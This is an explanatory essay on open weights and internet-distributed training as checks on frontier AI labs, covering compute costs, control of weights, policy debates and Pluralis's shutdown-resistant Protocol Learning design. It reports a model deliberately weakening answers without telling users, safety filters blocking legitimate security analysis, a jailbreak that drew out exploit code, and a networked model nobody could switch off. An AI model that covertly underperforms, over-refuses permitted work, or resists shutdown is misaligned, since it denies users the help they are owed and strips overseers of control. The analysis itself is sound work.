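# Open weights and distributed training as counterweights to frontier AI labs

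## Training a model, holding a model, and what a counterweight would be

Open weights and distributed training are two proposed ways to spread control over artificial intelligence beyond the frontier labs, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest current capability. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and change it. In distributed training, many independent owners of computers train a model together over the ordinary internet, so no single company has to own the machines. Advocates of each approach present it as a counterweight to these labs.

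People often call both open weights and distributed training "decentralized AI", but they are quite different. The companies behind the best-known Chinese families of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, trained their models in ordinary corporate data centers and then gave away the weights. People have also trained models over the internet on computers with many owners, but those models are far smaller. What either approach could take away from a frontier lab depends on what the lab has, which is easiest to see by following one model from start to finish.

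### The life of a model

K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a convenient example because its developers published the records of how they built it. The largest model has about 379 billion parameters, or weights. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives figures for each stage of building the models.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Gathering that much text is a large task, and about 10 trillion tokens of the team's data were synthetic, meaning that other models had generated them. The team used a cluster of Nvidia H200 chips, with eight chips per server and a separate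 400-gigabit-per-second link from each chip to the rest of the cluster. An ordinary internet connection carries a few hundred megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less, which is why developers have nearly always pretrained models inside one building.

The biggest training runs occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts. Money alone is not enough, because large runs are also technically difficult. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B broke down unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, a figure that Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) cite in *Agora* to show how fragile large clusters are. The K2 team saved a copy of the weights about every 250 steps so that it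 could roll back, and used small trial runs to choose settings that would have been ruinous to get wrong at full size.

Pretraining produces a base model, which knows a great deal but makes a poor assistant. The K2 team first trained theirs on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, partly to teach it to handle long documents. Post-training came next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training favors whatever scored well. The team trained separate specialists in search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, merged their weights in a few minutes, and used fine-tuning to correct the remaining weaknesses. All of this took 13.3 days.

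According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, post-training needs a moderate amount of computing and a lot of labor, because people have to write tasks, build checkers and work out what the model is bad at. Developers can shortcut this work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. The stronger model can be closed. The report also finds that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. This shift helps developers who start from someone else's base model.

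The developer now has a file, which for the largest K2-Horizon model is 758 gigabytes, or two bytes for each parameter. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (an API), or publish the file for download. Publishing costs almost nothing, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are out, and that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work anyway.

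Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a question. The chips need enough memory to hold the whole file. One eight-chip server of the kind the K2 team trained on has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the largest K2-Horizon. The smallest is 2.2 gigabytes and is meant for phones. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight release up to July 2026. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 5.6 terabytes and need at least five of these eight-chip servers. Compressed ("quantized") copies use fewer bits per weight, so they need less memory but lose some accuracy. People who don't want to own servers can pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access.

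### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out the standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D the number of tokens. The six comes from two steps. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training then works backward through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4N.

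N is often much smaller than the size of the model. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The largest K2-Horizon has 379 billion parameters and uses about 23.6 billion of them on any one token, so its pretraining comes to

6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (15.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The extra 1.9 trillion tokens add about an eighth to this. Fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens adds about 2%, though the formula leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts in reinforcement learning.

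The formula skips some of the work a model does in relating distant words to one another. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. A second, independent method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed achieved, which is typically 20% to 60%. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough to compare runs that differ a hundredfold.

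Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates the cost of a training run by dividing its total FLOP by the FLOP a chip actually delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent per chip. At Epoch's chip speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 40% utilization and an assumed rent of $2 an hour, K2-Horizon's largest pretraining run takes about 1.5 million chip-hours and costs about $3 million. This covers only the one successful run and excludes trial runs, synthetic data, failures and salaries.

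The run is also small by frontier standards. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It used over 200 times as much compute and would cost around $700 million under the same assumptions. Labs seldom publish these figures, so larger runs may well exist.

For a popular model, the chips used for inference can matter as much as those used for training. Generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, a third of what training on a token takes, so a service that has handled three tokens for every token in the pretraining data has done as much arithmetic as pretraining did.

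### Four powers

A company can "control" an AI model by deciding what gets trained, holding the weights, running the model, or improving it. A different party can do each of these.

Whoever pays for pretraining usually decides whether a model gets trained at all, and chooses its size, languages, subjects, and temperament, even when the materials come from elsewhere. About 70% of the pretraining text for *Motif 3* (2026) came from collections that the chipmaker Nvidia had published, but Motif's developers chose the mix, partly to strengthen the model's Korean.

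Holding the weights means having a complete copy of the model, which the original company can't take away by changing its policy, but it doesn't guarantee the ability to run it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing a model doesn't spread its capabilities everywhere at once, contrary to the common view, because running one at scale takes specialized chips, mostly in large clusters, that few can afford. Someone who only stores Kimi K3 on hard drives has an archive copy, while a host that rents out the model can run it but had no part in deciding what it would be.

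Improving a model means training it further, so it matters a good deal what the developer published besides the weights. Open-weights releases usually include only the weights, and the common phrase "open-source AI" doesn't distinguish them from fuller releases. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more: the code that prepared the data, the code that trained the model, the weights, and all the training data the law allows the developer to share, with a detailed description of the rest. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, while OLMo, from the research institute AI2, passed. The K2-Horizon release is unusually full, with 21.6 terabytes of data, the code, and 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

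With weights alone, an outsider can fine-tune the finished model but cannot see what went into it or continue training differently from an earlier checkpoint. A full release allows both, but a model is still harder to reproduce than open-source software. The Open Source Initiative itself contrasts AI models with the Linux kernel, the core of the best-known open-source operating system, whose working program anyone can reliably rebuild from readable source code. A laptop can rebuild the kernel, whereas rebuilding K2-Horizon's largest model from its published ingredients would take another 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the result would probably not be identical.

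### Four cases

Sorting models by who trained them and who ended up with the weights gives four cases.

| Case | Who decides what gets trained | Who holds the weights | Who can run them | Who can improve them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained centrally, kept closed (GPT, Claude, Gemini) | The lab | The lab | The lab and its cloud partners | The lab |
| Trained centrally, released (DeepSeek, Qwen) | The developer | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware, including hosts | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
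| Trained by many, released (Covenant-72B) | The organizers of the run | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware, including hosts | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
| Trained by many, held whole by nobody (the Pluralis design) | The organizers, or the contributors collectively | Nobody; each contributor has a slice | The contributors, acting together | The contributors, acting together |

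The second and third rows differ only in the first column, and by less than one might expect. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained over the internet and published. The training was permissionless, meaning anyone who followed the protocol and had the chips could join. But the organizers chose the design and the text, and the system assigned each participant a share of the data. Contributors supplied computing and could decline to take part, which is a real power but a much weaker one than choosing what to train. Whether the chips were in one place or many makes no practical difference to someone who downloads the model.

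In the last row, training is decentralized but the model is not open, though people tend to assume the two go together. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes a "Protocol Model" as one that many parties can train without trusting each other and whose full weights nobody can ever extract. The reason for the secrecy is financial. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that contributors can recoup their costs only if outsiders have to pay the network for access. Long's company, Pluralis Research, has partly implemented the design in Pluralis-8B. Each outside contributor held one slice of that model, while the company's own machines ran the first and last slices and saved the checkpoints; Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized". If the full design works, its customers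 will be in much the same position as a closed lab's, paying to send requests to a model they have no copy of. The differences will be who gets the money and who could switch the model off.

Multi-site training, in which one company joins several of its own data centers for a single run, is different from all of these cases. Kryś and colleagues call the one-company arrangement "distributed" and the community kind "decentralised", and they note that others use the words interchangeably. "Multi-site" for the first and "distributed" for training across many owners are clearer labels. Multi-site training is already a frontier practice. OpenAI used it for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, and Google's linked sites in Iowa and Nebraska are about 100 kilometers apart on a map that Kryś and colleagues reproduce. Companies train this way because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity.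 It leaves all four powers where they were, and the techniques that let volunteers train over slow links also help a large company spread a run across a continent.

### What would count as a counterweight

A counterweight is anything that limits what frontier labs can charge, refuse, withdraw or decide for others. Four questions make that definition testable:

1. Does it give customers somewhere else to go?
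2. Does it hold down prices?
3. Does it survive a cut-off by a company or a state?
4. Can its holders keep improving it without the original trainer?

Users of frontier labs' models have an alternative only if another model is good enough for the job and somebody is running it. The largest K2-Horizon model beats GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one test of tool use, but K2-Horizon's developers name expert-level science as its main gap. A company automating its office work might therefore switch now, though a physics group probably wouldn't.

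An alternative to the labs can exist and still be expensive, so price needs a separate test: whether labs charge less than they would without it. When a model's weights are public, any host can undercut any other, so the price of using the model should fall toward the cost of the chips. A network whose contributors must earn back the cost of training has no rival selling the same model, so it can charge more.

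Companies can cut off access to a model by closing an account or retiring the model, and states can do so by banning an export or ordering a service to stop. Someone who has downloaded the weights still has them in all of these cases. Someone who uses the model through a host keeps access only if the company or state has no power over the host, its chips or its payment system. A distributed training run is vulnerable to cut-offs earlier, while the model is still being trained and the contributors still depend on one another's machines.

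The question about improvement becomes more pressing with time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, a model that matched the frontier's training compute on the day of its release would have a twenty-fifth of the frontier's training compute two years later. Its holders can fine-tune it, distill from newer models and give it better tools, but nobody knows exactly how much of the gap this can close. Without a successor, a downloaded model could keep passing the cut-off test for decades while gradually ceasing to be a real alternative to the frontier labs.

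## The case for open weights as the counterweight

Supporters of open weights believe that a check on the frontier labs already exists, in the form of good models that anyone can download. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model.
2. Many hosts can serve the same model, and they have to compete for customers.
3. Users can inspect the model and change it.
4. None of this depends on who trained it.
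5. So every good open-weight model limits what every closed lab can charge, refuse, withdraw or decide for others, even if a large or foreign company trained it.

Opponents of open weights accept that a release is permanent. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this as one reason why open models may be riskier than closed ones. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that supporters see the developer's loss of control as the main attraction. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, wrote that his company exists to keep AI outside "centralized control exercised by states or corporations", according to The Next Web.

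Hosts matter because developers often lack the chips to serve their own models, and US export controls have left Chinese labs especially short of them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how publishing weights lets such a lab reach customers through other companies' existing data centers. A customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can take the same model to another, whereas Claude's customers can choose only among Anthropic and the few clouds it has approved.

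In an essay, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly describes a developer, Drew Breunig, who started using the Chinese models GLM and Kimi because they follow instructions better inside his own software, not to save money. But the engineer Addy Osmani reports in the same essay that almost nobody he works with changes the weights. They rewrite the instructions and tools around the model, which people can also do with closed models. The people who inspect open models are mostly researchers. With the weights on their own machines, they can tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between the two opaque in closed systems.

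### The industry letter

The most prominent statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 in which a group of companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). It began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by August 3.

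The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. They add that customers who run their own models keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. They admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also cite the history of open-source software and ask the government to fund shared datasets and tools and to widen access to computing.

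Many signatories would make money from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run models, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent them out. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host models, and would have much less to sell without published weights. Free models increase demand for what all of these companies sell. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence that the argument is right, though the signatories' interest doesn't refute it and gives open weights some rich defenders.

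The list also includes Google and OpenAI, two of the labs that open weights are supposed to restrain. OpenAI signed late. Two days before the date on the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Anthropic never signed, which makes Amodei's reply more useful as evidence. He agrees that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and he writes that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect US AI companies from competition. He rejects the signatories' safety claims. He thinks attackers may gain more than defenders from wide access, especially in biology, and he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models to settle such questions before release.

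### Permission and ownership

Andy Konwinski makes a more political argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks, which signed the letter, and he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects to the usual conclusion that a few companies should therefore control access. The people who run the labs may be thoughtful, he writes, but "good intentions are not a governance system". He argues that AI is becoming a basic productive resource like electricity or the railroads, so whoever controls access to it also decides who may build things and which research gets done.

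Konwinski's example is a policy for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed the policy in one paragraph of the model's 319-page documentation. Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, and by the next day the company had apologized and promised to make the limits visible. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. A developer could train a similar limit into an open-weight model before release, but couldn't add one later to copies that other people already hold.

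Konwinski wants more than downloadable models. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale computing and its own scientists, and he rejects "openness at all costs". He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He wants independent researchers to have a say in what the next model will be, which a university doesn't get by downloading Kimi K3.

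In the August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander frames open weights as a question of property. He writes that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, whereas a company lets people use a closed model temporarily and on its own terms. If AI becomes central to life, this difference could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs".

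Open-weight models can do legitimate work that closed models refuse. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, its staff first tried to analyze the attack with closed frontier models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. They ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept sensitive credentials in-house. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models, so it has an interest in promoting them.

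Alexander is neutral about open weights overall. Criminals can own and retrain a model too, and he expects governments to ban open release after the first serious disaster. He also writes that holders can use a model but not improve it. This is a little too strong, because fine-tuning can make a model better at particular jobs, but he is right in the sense he intends, which is that downloading a model doesn't turn its owner into a frontier lab.

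### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Both models used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only selected cybersecurity partners could use it. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

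The government didn't publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department most likely used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. The department had often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

Amazon researchers had unintentionally prompted the order by finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic ran the same exploit test on other models, all of them succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight family. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had taken a capability from Anthropic's customers that it could not take from anyone with a copy of Kimi.

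Customers lost access without warning. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On June 26 the government agreed to let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and by June 30 Anthropic had restored their access.

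When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Subscribers on the main plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and after that they needed usage credits.

Someone running downloaded weights on their own servers could not have lost the model that Friday evening, or had it returned with a stricter filter and new terms. Customers of an American host would have had less protection, since the Commerce Department can write to a host as easily as to a lab. But it would have to write to every host, and it would have little power over those abroad. A government can also forbid people to use weights they have already downloaded. In 2025, the department considered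 putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a license, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A law-abiding hospital would then have had to stop using a model it still had on its own servers.

The June episode is weaker evidence for open models as a fallback than it first appears. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that DeepSeek's V4 was roughly level with the older Opus 4.6, and that DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the frontier. Most people who lost Fable 5 could probably find a better substitute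 at Anthropic than at DeepSeek.

Downloaded weights would matter far more if an order covered all American models, and after June other governments had reason to plan for that. Z.ai saw an opportunity and released GLM-5.2 with a statement that a handful of rules should not be able to withdraw frontier intelligence. The company's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the shutdown.

### Does it matter who trained the model?

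China produces the best open-weight models, so much of the argument rests on the premise that it doesn't matter who trained a model. The signatories of the July letter relied on this premise without stating it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, points out that the letter avoids mentioning China, although a Chinese model had started the debate.

Critics of the premise can reply that a trainer also sets a model's values, decides what it refuses to discuss, and leaves gaps in what it knows, and that anyone who downloads the model gets all of these. There is good evidence for this worry. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025),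 an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals. More often, the answers omitted relevant or critical language and occasionally echoed official phrases, which a user is much less likely to notice than a refusal.

Where a model was made is a poor guide to its other values, though. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) took models' answers to a questionnaire about morals and the World Values Survey, and compared them with the answers of Chinese and American respondents. Even the Chinese models' answers were closer to those of the Americans than to those of the Chinese respondents.

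Defenders of the premise reply that post-training creates many of these traits and that more post-training can remove them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Rozado's finding that most chat models lean left on political tests while their base models are fairly neutral. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-studied case of removal. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes versions that refused less and still reasoned well after developers fine-tuned them on factual answers to suppressed questions. Other developers got similar results by finding and editing the weights most associated with censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed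 the camps existed. Most users don't need to know how to make these changes, because one competent team can publish a corrected version for others to use.

Correcting a model's views on one subject can also change its views on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics, and the model's views shifted the same way on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Its score on a standard math test moved by no more than one percentage point, so an ordinary capability check would have missed the change. The effect also appeared in Google's open-weight Gemma-3. GPT-4.1 is closed, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through its own service, so people can change some of a model's values without having its weights, as long as the lab permits it.

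Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to repair than refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, and the models resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge. The paper presents filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, but a government could order a lab to filter out mentions of a massacre or a banned religion in the same way. Someone with the weights would then have to notice the gap, find the missing text and pay for the extra training. The experiment covered only biology, and political history may be harder to filter because it appears in many kinds of writing.

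So once a model is public, who trained it matters less than critics fear, at least where people know what to correct. The developer still matters a great deal for future models. People who have Kimi K3's weights can try to change its political leanings, but if Moonshot stops releasing weights, they will need another developer with similar resources to train and publish a successor.

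## The case for distributed training as the counterweight

A company that publishes one model can keep the next one to itself, and supporters of distributed training see this as the weak point of open weights. They want people without a frontier lab's money to be able to train large models together. Pluralis Research, Covenant AI, Nous Research and Prime Intellect have all organized training over the internet. Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, has made the fullest case that the world needs distributed training.

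### Gifts from a few sponsors

*A Third Path* (Long, 2025) argues that open-source AI does not exist today, because the public gets only finished models that a few rich companies choose to give away. Outsiders can't help build the next Llama, and training their own model would cost millions of dollars. Even fuller releases, such as K2-Horizon's, depend on an institution willing to pay for the training.

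Long doesn't expect labs to keep giving away their model weights, because he thinks doing so is unprofitable. Long and colleagues connect this to what economists call the appropriability problem, in which producers who can't stop others from using a product for free have trouble recovering the cost of making it. Once a model's weights are public, any host can sell access to it without having paid for the training. Long wrote in 2024 that free release is a good way for a lagging lab to win users and developers, but that a lab spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars must eventually get a return. If he is right, labs will become less willing to release their weights as they catch up with the frontier.

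Jake Brukhman's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, July 2026) applies the argument to current sponsors, pointing to three consecutive closed models from Alibaba and to Meta's move toward a mixture of open and closed releases. Brukhman's investment firm, CoinFund, co-led Pluralis's $7.6 million seed round, and his account is rather enthusiastic. He writes that Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs, whereas Avraham and colleagues, who ran the training, counted 330 contributor machines.

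Free models bring business to the chipmakers and cloud companies that signed the July letter, so these companies have a reason to sponsor them. The argument is therefore too strong if it means that free release can never pay. But the case for distributed training depends only on the weaker claim that any sponsor can stop and that the people who rely on the releases have no say in the decision.

Even a company that specializes in distributed training can depend on models that other companies release. Nous Research, whose stated mission is to "open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence", announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would pretrain its own models on Psyche, its training network. It also announced that it would build Hermes 4 on a 36-billion-parameter model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had released.

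A supporter of open weights might answer that models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, so nobody will have much power over anyone else. Long replies that kerosene became uniform in quality and fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 in thirty years, yet by then Standard Oil had used its influence over distribution to secure a complete monopoly. He expects most people to use whichever models the big technology companies build into their existing products. This is a good warning against treating low prices as proof of competition, but it's also a problem for Pluralis, which would have to reach the same customers without owning any of those products.

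### Where the computing would come from

If sponsors can withdraw their support, only people who can train their own models don't depend on sponsors. Volunteers have never supplied nearly enough computing power for such training. Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in March 2020, when over two million devices were helping with COVID-19 research. Meta planned to buy 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, and Long estimates that these would have roughly 300 times Folding@home's peak capacity.

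In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) used the example of Bitcoin, which pays people to run computers, to argue that a network with the right rewards could gather far more computing power than any company. Bitcoin mining used about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, an average of 17 gigawatts, while Meta's 350,000 chips would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Such a network might pay more for each operation, but Long expected it to train the largest models and therefore the best ones.

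Bitcoin shows that payment can attract an enormous amount of privately owned hardware. But most miners use chips that can only mine, and their machines hardly need to communicate, whereas machines training a model exchange data constantly. Bitcoin also pays out about every ten minutes, while people training a model may wait months to find out whether anyone will buy access to it. Long's assumption that the largest model wins also looks weaker than it did in 2024, since recent gains have come increasingly from post-training.

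### Protocol Learning

Long's plan for paying contributors is called Protocol Learning. The network cuts a model into slices of consecutive layers and gives each machine one slice. The training data passes through the slices in order. Contributors receive credentials, a kind of share in the model, in proportion to the computing they supply. Using the finished model requires credentials, so contributors can sell access to customers.

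Long accepts that anyone who had all the slices could run the model more cheaply in one data center and undercut the network, so the credentials keep their value only if no contributor ever has them all. He calls the secrecy of the weights the "single compromise" in the design, since the code, data and training method can all be public.

The network also has to catch contributors who claim payment for work they haven't done. Ideally, each machine would send a short mathematical proof that it did the work along with its results. In 2024 Long knew of no practical way to do this for frontier models, partly because rounding makes two machines produce slightly different answers to the same calculation. Alternatively, contributors can put down a deposit. The network repeats some of their calculations, and anyone it catches cheating loses the deposit. But people then need spare cash as well as a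 computer to take part.

### How the network keeps the slices apart

Giving each machine one slice isn't enough to keep the model secret. Someone could copy a slice, rejoin under another name to get a different one, and repeat until they had the whole model. Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models so that slices copied at different times don't work together.

The principle is easiest to see with ordinary numbers. Suppose one machine multiplies its results by 7 before passing them on, and the next machine divides by 7. The final answer stays the same. If the two machines later switch from 7 to 12, an old copy of the first slice will no longer fit a new copy of the second. The real system uses a large random matrix, M, and builds M and its inverse into the weights on either side of the boundary:

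(V × M) × (M⁻¹ × U) = V × U

Here V is the last set of weights in one slice and U is the first set in the next. The machines then delete M and repeat the process with a new matrix perhaps 30 seconds later.

Participants can translate between one period and the next, so in a model with standard transformer layers a thief needs every slice within three consecutive periods. Suppose the model has S slices, the network keeps R copies of each, and the thief controls a fraction p of the machines. The chance of success within T periods is then about

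(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

as long as 3pR is small. With 20 slices, 10 copies of each and 0.1% of the machines, a thief's chance over a million periods, or nearly a year, is less than one in 10²⁴. Without the changing matrices, the same thief would almost certainly have the whole model after a thousand periods. But the protection weakens quickly against a larger thief. By the paper's more exact formula, someone with 3% of the machines would almost certainly succeed within the year, unless the network took further precautions, such as keeping each machine on the same slice. A large company or a government might well be able to afford 3%.

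The team tested the method on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Changing the matrices 10,000 times left the models' predictions almost unchanged, and changing them every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3%. When the team joined mismatched slices of a Llama model, the result performed about as badly as an untrained model, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train one from scratch.

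That would deter most individuals, but it falls short of Long's own 2024 definition, under which stealing a model must cost more than training it. A rival with a large cluster might still steal a model to save 40%. The team also ran every test as a simulation on a single machine, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. Nor can the method prevent distillation, because customers can train another model on the answers they buy.

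### What users would give up

Protocol Learning answers the funding problem by giving up much of what makes open weights useful. A hospital couldn't keep a copy of the model in case the network closed. Hugging Face couldn't have kept its credentials in-house while investigating its break-in, because an outside machine holding the model's first slice would have had to process its requests. Developers who wanted to correct a model's political answers, as they did with DeepSeek-R1, would need the network's agreement.

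The effect on price is harder to predict. The network would have no outside rival selling the same model, but if thousands of people owned credentials and could sell them freely, they might undercut one another.

Long replies that the network would spread ownership without spreading copies. The contributors would share the decisions that a closed lab makes alone, and a small country could become a part-owner without building a frontier cluster. Long also claims a safety advantage over open weights, because anyone who wanted to remove the model's safeguards would have to persuade the other owners.

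This would be a real check on any one company, but those with more computing power would get more shares, so the largest owners of chips would have the most influence. Long points out that conventional data centers can join these networks too, so a cloud company could become the biggest shareholder. People who only used the model would have little more say than ChatGPT's customers have now.

Pluralis's writings also differ on how open such a model would be to inspection. Long promises better auditing than open weights provide, while Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would prevent some safety evaluations. Both claims can be true if they refer to different kinds of inspection. An outsider could check whether the training data left out a massacre, but couldn't search the model's weights for a hidden behavior.

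### The No-Off Problem

Long thinks the most serious long-term risk of Protocol Learning is that nobody could switch off a dangerous model, which he calls the No-Off Problem. A few managers can cut the power to a data center, but a network can keep running its model as long as enough machines stay online to hold all the slices of the model. To stop it, the machines' owners would have to withdraw at about the same time and give up their income, and that income would tempt newcomers to replace them. Long also worries that a sufficiently capable model could influence people to add more machines.

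Sabotage might stop a dangerous model while it was still in training. Outsiders could join the network and submit false results, accepting the loss of their deposits. But better protection against cheats would also make this harder. If the network could check all work almost perfectly and with little computation, sabotage would fail, and Long thinks the only remaining option might be to disrupt the physical communications network.

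The same resistance to shutdown would let the network survive an order like the one against Fable 5. Long concludes that shared control and public training methods would still reduce the overall risk, but he offers no measurements to support this judgment. Open weights have a milder version of the problem. Nobody can recall every copy, but each one is on hardware that somebody can turn off.

### Who controls the networks now

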